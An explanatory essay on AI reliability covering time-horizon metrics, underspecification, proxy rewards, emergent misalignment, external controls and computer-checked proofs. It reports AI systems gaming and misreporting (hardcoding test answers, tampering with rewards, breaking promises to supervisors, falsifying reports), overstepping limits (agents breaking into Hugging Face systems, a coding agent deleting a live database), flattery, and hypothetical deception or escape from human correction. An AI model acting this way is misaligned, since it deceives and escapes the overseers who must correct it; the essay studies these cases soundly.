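The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) replaces METR's straight-line assumption with a flexible curve, fitted to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI systems is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could support the delay view, because today's 99% horizons probably lie in or near that flat stretch, and a model that became dependable on 3-minute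 tasks might soon become dependable on 30-minute ones.

### Does the risk rise or fall during a task?

Instead of assuming Ord's constant hazard rate, other researchers fitted curves in which the hazard can rise or fall during a task, and the fits pointed to a fall. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Ord himself concluded in 2026 that agents' hazard rates decline during a task and that agents probably have no half-life.

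A declining hazard makes high reliability harder to reach because failures are concentrated near the start of a task. For the same 50% horizon, an agent with a declining hazard therefore fails more often on short tasks than one with a constant hazard. An analysis by Hamilton, which Zhao summarises, describes the decline with a shape number that equals 1 for a constant hazard and is smaller for a falling one. Hamilton's values for leading models lie between 0.6 and 0.9. At 0.6, the delay for 99% reliability grows from 22 months to about 37.

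But a curve of this kind cannot show that the hazard falls within a task, because it mixes tasks of different difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half. It succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks. If the same constant hazard applied to every task, its success rate on eight-hour tasks would be 8%. Instead it is 36%, with almost all the successes on the easier tasks. A curve fitted to these averages would make the agent's hazard appear to fall as it works, although the hazard is constant within every task.

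Zhao proves that a mixture of constant-hazard tasks can exactly reproduce any logistic horizon curve with a β of 1 or less. If β is below 1, tasks with falling, constant or rising hazards can all produce the same curve, so measuring it more precisely can't distinguish them. β is 1 or less when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as Kwa and colleagues found. A β above 1 would point to a rising hazard in Zhao's model, but estimates of β are unsettled. Zhao's fit to METR's older data gives 1.11 for GPT-5, which would cut the delay for 99% reliability to less than 22 months. In the newer data, only one model in 20 has a β above 1.

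Running each task more than once provides some of the missing information. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at an equally difficult two-hour task. If the hazard rises during a task, succeeding twice at the one-hour task is more likely. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's published runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard. In the older data, the runs suggested a rising hazard for all five leading models. The result was weaker in the newer data, and it disappeared when Zhao used only the tasks that people had actually timed.

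Even this comparison assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task on its own. Zhao tested the assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. The 24-step version of each chain was identical to the first half of the 48-step version. The open model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48.

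Three more experiments gave the same result. In one, a second model, gpt-oss-20b, lost 31.5 percentage points on the common steps when the chain went from 48 to 96. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the request. For Qwen3-8B, these added 144 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), a tiny amount by current standards. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the chain as a fresh task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the error rate dropped back to the level of a short task.

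This result comes from two fairly small models on one artificial puzzle, without tools, so the size of the effect may be very different for agents doing real work. It still shows that errors in long tasks need not come from compounding alone, since the individual steps can also get harder. If steps fail because the task around them is long, splitting the work at points where someone can check the intermediate result would help even without a better model.

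Zhao's proof does not change the delays in the table, because they depend on the average curve, not on what produces it. But the average may describe few tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Moss, in work that Zhao also summarises, found that allowing for such differences changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. For someone who needs the same job done every day, which third the job falls into matters more than the model's horizon.

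### People fail at long tasks too

The human experts in METR's 2025 study were far from perfectly reliable. They succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at the longer tasks and 236 of 249 attempts (95%) at tasks that take up to 30 seconds. A model that fails half of the longer tasks is therefore not obviously worse than these experts.

METR discards failed human attempts when it estimates how long a task takes, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for the failures raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so this correction does little to weaken the argument for a delay.

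These people also had no earlier experience of the project, and METR asked them to finish as quickly as possible. When Kwa and colleagues compared people on a few of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The 51% therefore reflects how capable newcomers perform in a hurry, and is a poor guide to how often an experienced employee gets a familiar job right.

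People's success also falls more slowly as tasks get longer. Ord observed that they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would be about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%. People may be better at noticing and repairing their own mistakes, in which case current AI systems have a real weakness on long work. Ord points out that the slower decline could also arise because the graph pools people of different ability, which flattens the curve just as pooling easy and hard tasks does.

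The human data also show how badly these extrapolations can go wrong. With Hamilton's shape number for people, about 0.37, and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, the curve fits their results on both the longest and the shortest tasks quite well. It also implies a 99% horizon of about 0.06 seconds, which is absurd, since people reliably do many things that take longer. Presumably some of the failures came from haste, unclear instructions or a poor match between person and task, but fitting the curve this way attributes them all to a limit on human reliability. The same error may affect the estimates for models.

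### What a 50% threshold leaves out

The explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* raises the objection that many real tasks need a success rate well above 50%. METR uses the 50% threshold because it is the easiest to estimate, and Ord mentions uses that might need 99% or even 99.9999%. Under the half-life model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours reaches 99.9999% only on tasks that last a fifth of a second.

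Measuring the higher thresholds directly would be difficult. METR says that it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty ones could ruin the result. If 3 of the 228 tasks in its current data were impossible because of errors, even a perfect agent would score only 98.7%. Such errors are a realistic possibility, as the faulty airline tasks in the Princeton study show.

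The one direct measurement of consistency favours the delay view. Merlet Echavarría, whose results Zhao reports, used METR's repeated runs to find the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four. This length was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, a difference that models make up in four to five months at the current pace. The estimate doesn't rely on extrapolating to 99%, but it does assume that the ratio will stay the same as horizons grow.

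Even if reliability followed capability after a constant delay, people would still encounter the reliability gap in everyday use. Under the half-life model, an agent with a 2-hour horizon is capable but not dependable on tasks between about 2 minutes (its 99% horizon) and 2 hours. When the horizon reaches 40 hours, that range runs from 35 minutes to 40 hours. The agent has become more reliable on each task, but there is now far more work that it can do and cannot be trusted with. People who always give agents the hardest work the agents can manage will keep seeing frequent failures. This may be part of why the Princeton group finds that reliability lags, while someone who follows a fixed set of tasks sees it catching up.

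The delay view is weakest on tasks that people find trivial. An agent with a 40-hour horizon should fail a 10-second task about once in 20,000 attempts under the half-life model, and about once in 2,000 under METR's curve. Yet the best models in *Humanity's First Exam* got 2% to 4% of the prompts wrong on a single attempt. The comparison is unfair to the models, because the exam selected for failures and METR's tasks are mostly software. Still, it means that a long horizon in software does not guarantee reliability on easy tasks of another kind. Ord himself noted that AI systems fail at some spatial problems that people solve very quickly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models in METR's latest tests were also weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding. A delay estimated from software tasks is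 a poor guide to when either weakness will go away.

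## The view that training gives only indirect control over behaviour

Some researchers and philosophers think that waiting for better models will not solve the reliability problem, because developers control a model's behaviour only indirectly, by choosing its training data and how it is scored. On this view, a model can keep getting better at its tasks while its developers still cannot tell what it will do in a situation they never tried. The delay view, by contrast, treats today's failures as mistakes that better models will make less often.

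### From scores to behaviour

Developers cannot write honesty directly into an assistant's weights, so they train it on examples of honest answers and reward answers that a grader, often another program, marks as honest. But training strengthens whatever earned the high marks, which may or may not be honesty.

Models that have learned different behaviours can get the same score in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent whose developers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. As long as the coin stayed there, the developers could not tell from the score which behaviour the agent had learned.

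A test could expose the difference, but only if someone thought to move the coin. Testers can try very few of the situations in which a model will be used. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ possible 20-word requests. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. A model that behaves well in tests may therefore still behave badly elsewhere.

More can go wrong as agents become more capable, because people give them longer jobs and more powerful tools. If the job is original research, the agent has to acquire facts and skills that its training never covered, so it works further from anything its developers tested. A more capable agent can also find ways to get a high score that its developers did not foresee. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* that in July 2026 OpenAI agents under evaluation broke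 into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Hardly anyone disputes that developers shape behaviour indirectly, or that tests cover few situations. People disagree about how much to conclude from the fact that many different models could get the same scores. Training is more likely to produce some of these models than others, so the number of possible bad ones matters less than how often training produces one.

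### Who holds this view

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI. Its memo *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* describes modern systems as "grown" by automated processes rather than designed. One of its examples is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok's instructions told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them, and it went on to call itself "MechaHitler" and post antisemitic remarks. Musk tried to fix Grok's behaviour by editing its instructions, and complained that the problem lay in the underlying model. Eventually the instructions told Grok not to look up what Musk, xAI or Grok itself had said about controversial topics. MIRI concludes that developers can only patch such faults one at a time, by trial and error, with little insight into their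 cause.

MIRI's cases show that developers often fail to get the behaviour they intend. They don't give a failure rate, because MIRI collected failures rather than sampling ordinary use. Some of the most alarming cases, such as models resorting to blackmail, also come from artificial scenarios.

A more theoretical version of the argument concerns what feedback changes inside a model. Suppose training penalises an agent whenever it edits the file that holds its test results. The agent may come out of training with a general disposition to leave such files alone. Or it may have acquired a false belief that editing them never works, or a narrow block on one particular command. All three produce the same behaviour in training, but they lead to different behaviour later, when the agent discovers that editing works or finds another route to the file.

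The philosopher Marcus Arvan takes the strongest form of this view in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article in Scientific American. He points out that a model might have learned to tell people the truth, or to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity on a certain date and then lie. Any amount of evidence from before that date fits both rules equally well. Arvan says that infinitely many misaligned rules fit any set of safety tests, and concludes that aligning AI with human values is "a fool's errand". He thinks research into the inner workings of models cannot help either, because it too can examine only a tiny part of what a model might do.

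*Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (Dung, 2023) makes a more moderate case based on existing systems. Dung calls a system aligned if it tries to do what its designers want. A chess program that loses to mediocre players is still aligned, because it is trying to win and only lacks the skill. By this standard, a model that miscounts coffee mugs lacks capability, while one that misleads users to win their approval is misaligned. More capable models should get better at counting mugs, but it is less clear that they will stop misleading people, because capability also makes them better at misleading.

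Dung looks at false or offensive statements by language models, and at game-playing agents that exploit flaws in their scoring. He infers that misalignment is hard to detect, predict and remedy, is not specific to one design or training method, and is the default outcome of machine learning. He expects more capable systems to be harder to align and to do more harm when misaligned. But he observes that misalignment tends to make a system less useful, which is grounds for some optimism because it gives companies a commercial reason to fix the cases they can see.

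### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that the coin problem also occurs in practical systems. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test data but behave differently in use.

An epidemic, which they also use as an illustration, makes the idea precise. In the early weeks, the number of infected people grows roughly as

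I(t) = I₀ · e^((β − γ)t)

where I₀ is the number at the start, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others, and γ is the rate at which infected people recover. Early case counts reveal only the difference between β and γ. Rates of 0.3 and 0.1 per day produce the same early growth as rates of 0.6 and 0.4, so the data cannot favour either pair. Yet under the standard equations, the epidemic eventually infects 94% of people with the first pair of rates and 58% with the second.

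D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of models with the same data and the same program, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. Their image classifiers had almost identical accuracy on the standard test but differed much more on pixelated pictures. In a medical example, models checked photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic eye disease. Their accuracy was about equal on photographs from familiar types of camera but varied more on a type that was missing from the training data. A hospital with the new camera could have received a better or worse model by chance, and could not have found out which from the test scores.

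These were differences of degree. All the classifiers had learned to recognise objects, and none did anything bizarre. A developer who knows a new camera is coming can also test for it. The experiment is good evidence that classifiers with equal scores can differ in ways that matter in practice, but it doesn't support Arvan's suggestion that a model might behave well for years and then turn on people.

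When developers use reinforcement learning to train a language model on problems with checkable answers, the score depends only on the final answer, so the wording of the model's reasoning is free to change. Recent models have begun to reason in strange and seemingly nonsensical language. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) proves that this kind of training permits unlimited drift, while fine-tuning on worked examples does not. In Koller's experiments, the drift arose when models learned kinds of reasoning that developers could not draw out of the base model.

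This matters because people read a model's written reasoning to check what it is doing. Koller also proves that developers cannot limit the drift without limiting the expected reward, so keeping the reasoning readable may mean giving up some performance. In practice, the loss from a modest limit could be very small.

### Scores that stand in for what people want

Underspecification would be a problem even if the score measured exactly what developers want. In practice, they use a proxy reward, a score that stands in for what they want but can differ from it.

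On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model was flattering users and endorsing their doubts and angry impulses. According to OpenAI, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward signal that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release.

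OpenAI didn't intend to build a model that flatters people, but it rewarded approval, and flattery is one way to get approval. The trial was also unlikely to reveal the problem, because people tend to like being flattered. But OpenAI noticed it and reversed the update within days, so the case also shows that developers can correct some failures they didn't predict.

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy offer a general reason why rewards go wrong. People value ends for their own sake and means because they expect them to lead to those ends, but a reward often mixes the two. For example, a person rating medical answers may prefer confident ones because confident doctors are usually right. If the reward then treats confidence as good in itself, a model can earn a high reward with a confident but wrong answer.

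Models also learn to exploit flaws in a score without being told to. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) trained models on four games with built-in loopholes, including one where the model could tamper with its reward and one where it evaluated itself. The models often learned to use the loopholes. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current systems in ordinary use routinely write the expected answers into a program so that it passes its tests, or play down problems with their work.

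### Does training teach models to please the grader?

A model might learn each of these tricks separately. It might also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

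The full paper, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues' *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes a way to separate them. The researchers fine-tuned copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, until the copies treated the contents as fact. One copy might learn that graders reward single quotation marks in computer code while users prefer double ones. Another copy learned the reverse. The style makes no difference to how the program runs. If f is one of the two styles, the measure is

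gap = (rate of f when the grader rewards f and users prefer the other style) − (rate of f when the preferences are the other way round)

A gap of 100 points means the model always follows the grader's preference, and −100 means it always follows the users'. Contrasting the two preferences is necessary because a model that learned only about the grader's might reasonably infer that users share it.

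The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They used three points of coding style and 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of the other parties. The trend was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and weaker or mixed in the other two.

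The most worrying result comes from a test of honesty in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it cannot finish the job without it. Some copies of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Early version | Late version |
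|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

The late version had already been breaking the promise about 87% of the time before it saw the documents, so that rate doesn't mean they taught it to lie. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, and it then mostly kept its word. The late version could therefore keep a promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report.

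To check the method, the researchers trained three other models, one each to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. The measure mostly told them apart, but in three of the four sets of tasks it showed the model trained to please users slightly favouring the grader. This makes the size of any one gap hard to interpret, but a constant bias would not by itself produce an upward trend. Later versions may also absorb the documents better, which could magnify a preference they already had. The researchers found that neither this nor several other explanations they examined adequately accounted for the rise.

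The o3 result comes from one run of one company's model, without the safety training that released models receive. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeats the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and finds no such effect. This was a training-course project on a different model with different training, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning can leave a model no more inclined to please its grader than before.

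More varied training may explain part of the difference between models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* proposes the same hypothesis and presents an earlier toy model in which reward-seeking can start out extremely rare and still dominate by the end if training is varied enough.

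Suppose a training run consists of 100,000 attempts, split evenly among the kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind has 10,000 chances to earn reward if there are 10 kinds, but only 10 chances if there are 10,000 kinds. Working out what the grader checks can earn reward in all 100,000 attempts in both cases.

This is a problem for developers, because more varied training is also the obvious remedy for underspecification. If the coin moves around during training, a model that always runs to the right no longer scores well. But a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards scores well wherever the coin is, so varied training doesn't penalise it. Redwood Research describes the tendency in current systems as "somewhat incoherent", and its *Fitness-Seekers* says it is far from certain that models with settled motives of this kind will arise, partly because developers have techniques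 that discourage them.

### When narrow training spreads

Training a model on one kind of behaviour sometimes changes others that seem unrelated. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI. Yet when asked open questions on other subjects, the fine-tuned model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans or gave dangerous advice. It did so in about a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions, and less often on a broader set. The original GPT-4o almost never did.

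The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the request, so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a security class. That model did not start to misbehave more broadly, so the code alone was not enough to cause the problem. The broader misbehaviour apparently depended on what the original examples implied about an assistant that would secretly write such code.

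Later work found a plausible cause. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that became stronger with this sort of training. One was most active on text that quotes morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the model misbehave, and weakening it in the misbehaving models improved their behaviour. Presumably, pretraining had given the model a general representation of bad characters, and training on bad code strengthened it. The training algorithm may find that change more easily than a habit confined to code.

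Cheating on tests can spread in a similar way. Redwood Research trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its tests, and Højmark and colleagues measured how far it sided with the grader on one point of coding style. The average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose much less, from 2 points to 15. Neither model's training was about coding style.

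These experiments support the claim that developers can't predict a model's behaviour just from the examples they train it on. They also suggest that the effects of training spread in an understandable way. If training on bad code strengthens a bad character in the model, training on good examples may strengthen a good one, and Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour. But this explanation came only after the unexpected behaviour had appeared, and developers need to predict such behaviour in advance.

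### Finite tests don't prove much about people either

The most important reply is that the argument applies to nearly everything. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem in 1955 for all reasoning from experience. Every emerald examined so far fits the rule that emeralds are green, but it also fits the rule that emeralds are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. We don't conclude from this that the colour of emeralds is unpredictable.

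The same is true of people and software. A bank that hires a cashier after a trial month cannot prove that the cashier will be honest in the second month. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and its developers test almost none of them. Yet banks hire cashiers, and people rely on computers to add. So the strength of the argument depends on how reliably good behaviour carries over from tested situations to untested ones.

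We have better reasons to expect consistent behaviour from the adding program and the cashier than from a model. An engineer can audit the program's code, which nobody can do with a model's weights. The bank can draw on long experience of how people behave, while developers have had only months to observe each new model. The cashier faces prosecution for theft, and different cashiers have different weaknesses, while every copy of a model has the same ones.

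Still, language models behave much more regularly than we would expect from Arvan's argument. They handle enormous numbers of requests that no one tested, usually in roughly the way their developers intended. Infinitely many rules also fit all the mathematics problems in a model's training data and give nonsense on the next one, yet models do solve new problems. Counting the possible rules therefore can't show that good behaviour won't carry over to new situations, because the same reasoning would wrongly imply that skill won't carry over either.

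Those who hold the view can answer that skill is different, because an agent with a wrong picture of the world fails at its tasks and gets a lower score, whereas one with the wrong aim may still get full marks. *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) describes a theorem by Richens and colleagues that gives some support to the first half of this answer. The theorem covers agents that can observe their whole environment and whose choices involve no randomness. If such an agent performs well enough on every goal in a sufficiently rich family of multi-step tasks, it must contain a good estimate of P(s′|s, a), the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′.

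If the tasks are varied enough, scores can therefore determine part of what is inside a model, but here that part is the model's ability to predict. Two agents could know equally well how a company's payment system works, and only one of them might ask before sending money. The argument seems strongest when it rests on this asymmetry, which explains how a model can become more skilled without becoming more trustworthy and doesn't depend on counting imaginary rules.

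Arvan accepts the comparison with people, and thinks we can get adequately aligned behaviour from AI only as we get it from each other, through policing and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad. But if that works tolerably well for people, whose minds we can't verify either, then the impossibility of proof is a reason to care about the safeguards around the model, including who can check its work and stop it, rather than to give up on safe AI.

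### Today's systems and superhuman ones

The argument supports the claim that developers cannot fully determine how today's systems behave. GPT-4o's flattery, the o3 experiments and the insecure-code study are all evidence for this, and few developers would deny it. Users should therefore expect some failures of a kind no one predicted. It doesn't follow that such failures are frequent, or that developers can't correct them.

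Models don't necessarily get worse with each generation. In the Princeton data, newer models broke an airline's rules much less often than Claude 3 Haiku did. This counts against any simple version of Dung's expectation that alignment gets harder as capability grows, since following rules depends partly on understanding them. It is weaker evidence about situations where a model could gain by breaking a rule unnoticed, because the airline tasks weren't designed to create such situations.

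The other claim is that people could not control an AI system far more capable than themselves, and that such a system might kill or permanently disempower them. This is MIRI's main concern. MIRI quotes a 2023 OpenAI statement that people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than they are, so training that depends on human supervision will not scale to such systems.

That claim needs further premises. Dung sets out the two most familiar, both from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The other is that survival, resources and power are useful for most goals, so a highly capable system would tend to seek them whatever its other goals were. Dung does not try to settle whether these premises are true. The experiments on o3 don't show whether they are true either, because a model that breaks a promise to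 finish a coding task may have no long-term goal.

Today's failures show that developers can train a model towards one thing and get another without noticing. This is usually tolerable now because they find out afterwards and change the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. That remedy works only if people can recognise the fault and the system cannot stop them from fixing it. Both conditions might fail with a superhuman system.

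## The view that dependable systems can be built around undependable models

Even if developers cannot fully determine how a model behaves, they can decide what it has access to and what happens to its output before anyone relies on it. On this view, the model itself need not be dependable as long as the whole system of model, checks, permissions and people is. Engineers have long built dependable systems from parts that fail. The internet often loses or damages packets of data, yet files arrive intact because the receiving computer detects missing or damaged packets and the sender resends them.

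Networks can carry data reliably over unreliable links because a quick, simple calculation detects damaged packets. A model's wrong answer may look just like a right one, so how dependable a system built around it can be depends much on what checks exist for the task.

### Assisting a person or acting alone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also of the Princeton group, argue for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think discussions of control focus too much on two extremes: aligning the model and then leaving safety decisions to it, or having a person approve everything it does. Approving everything usually removes much of the benefit of automation, so the person either starts approving actions without checking them or loses out to a less careful competitor. They favour methods in between, such as monitoring that calls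 in a person only when something looks wrong. They expect market forces to push companies towards such controls, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business.

The controls a model needs depend on its role. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish systems that assist a person from systems that act alone. A programmer can read a coding assistant's suggestion before using it, and the researchers think this is why such assistants spread so widely despite their errors. A customer-service chatbot's answer reaches the customer without anyone checking it for mistakes first. They conclude that the more a system does alone, the more reliable it needs to be.

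The distinction depends on what the person does. If the programmer accepts suggestions without reading them, the assistant is acting alone, whatever the company calls it.

### Controls outside the model

A company that wants a supervisor to approve refunds above $500 need not rely on the model's instructions. It can put the rule into its payment software, which refuses larger refunds until a supervisor approves them. The model may still misunderstand the rule, but it can no longer break it. (The software also has to add up refunds to the same customer, or the agent could pay out $900 in two halves.)

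Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wants companies to apply this principle to all their advanced models. *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) compares a model to a powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. Nadella argues that the controls on what a model can access and do must sit outside it, that every meaningful action should leave a tamper-proof record, and that an authorised person should always be able to pause the model or shut it down mid-task. He also warns that companies that use one opaque model to watch another can end up with "nested black boxes".

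Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. To be able to undo an agent's actions, a company has to prepare, for instance by keeping backups or holding each payment for a day before sending it. Limited permissions can prevent the harm. With read-only access, Replit's coding assistant could not have deleted the live database. But it also could not have updated any records, and people give agents access so that they can do work like that.

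These controls limit the damage from errors but don't make the answers right. An agent can wrongly refuse a $40 refund without exceeding its permissions. Permissions are also enforced by software, and a capable agent may find a way around them, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic partly because they predict that AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people using AI. Anyone who expects far more capable systems, as MIRI does, has reason to doubt that the controls would work.

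### A proof that a computer can check

In mathematics, a good check makes the reliability of the model almost irrelevant. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People can trust the result without reading those lines or knowing how many mistakes Claude made on the way. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one checking program accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes.

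The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. It used four criteria from Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026): the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, the code compiles, the code proves this statement and not some other one, and the proof is valid. Computers can do nearly all of this work except judging what the statement means.

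That judgment is easy to get wrong. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Experts had already vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but newer subjects take more work. An AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked an important part of them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 mathematics papers with accompanying Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed the checker could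 easily assume so.

The checking software can also have bugs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that powerful AI models led to a spike in the bugs people found in Lean's proof checkers in 2026. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, although Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked to. Lean's developers already recommended running several separately written checkers, in the hope that a bug in one would not be in the others.

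Breitner has since created con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. The proof covers the program's logic but not the compiler that turns it into machine code, so Breitner also used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, explains that the two versions use different compilers, which are very unlikely to have the same bug.

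Claude wrote con-leche and its correctness proof under Breitner's close supervision. A computer checked that proof, and checkers that other people wrote also accepted Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. So nobody has to trust Claude on either proof, and the argument isn't circular, even though Claude also helped to find Alpöge's proof.

People could trust the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis before they understood it. Two days after the proof's release, a 265-page draft guide by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Very few other kinds of work let people rely on a result that nobody can yet fully explain.

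### When checkers make the same mistakes

Most tasks have no equivalent of a proof checker. A company might instead ask three AI models whether a refund is justified and go with the majority. Suppose each model is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time and the extra models achieve nothing.

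Real checkers probably fall in between. Suppose half of each model's errors are shared by all three, so that in 5% of cases they all err. In the other 95%, each errs independently with probability 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, and a majority errs about 0.8% of the time. The overall error rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008, or about 5.8%.

| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
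| One checker | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
| Majority of five | 0.9% | 5.1% | 10% |
| Majority of eleven | 0.03% | 5.0% | 10% |

Adding checkers helps only with errors the checkers don't share. In the middle column, going from three checkers to eleven lowers the error rate by less than one percentage point, and no number of checkers brings it below 5%. Adding one checker that makes different errors would help more.

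A stricter rule has the same limit. If the company pays a refund only when all three models approve it, independent models approve 0.1% of unjustified refunds, but models that share half their errors still approve 5%. The strict rule also blocks justified refunds. If each model wrongly rejects 10% of them, three independent models would together block 27%. Lean's users can require every checker to accept a proof because good checkers very rarely reject a valid one.

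Models can share errors because they learned from similar data, and copies of one model have the same weaknesses. Agents that work together can also pick up errors from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. They were forbidden to write code just to satisfy a test, and told to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly.

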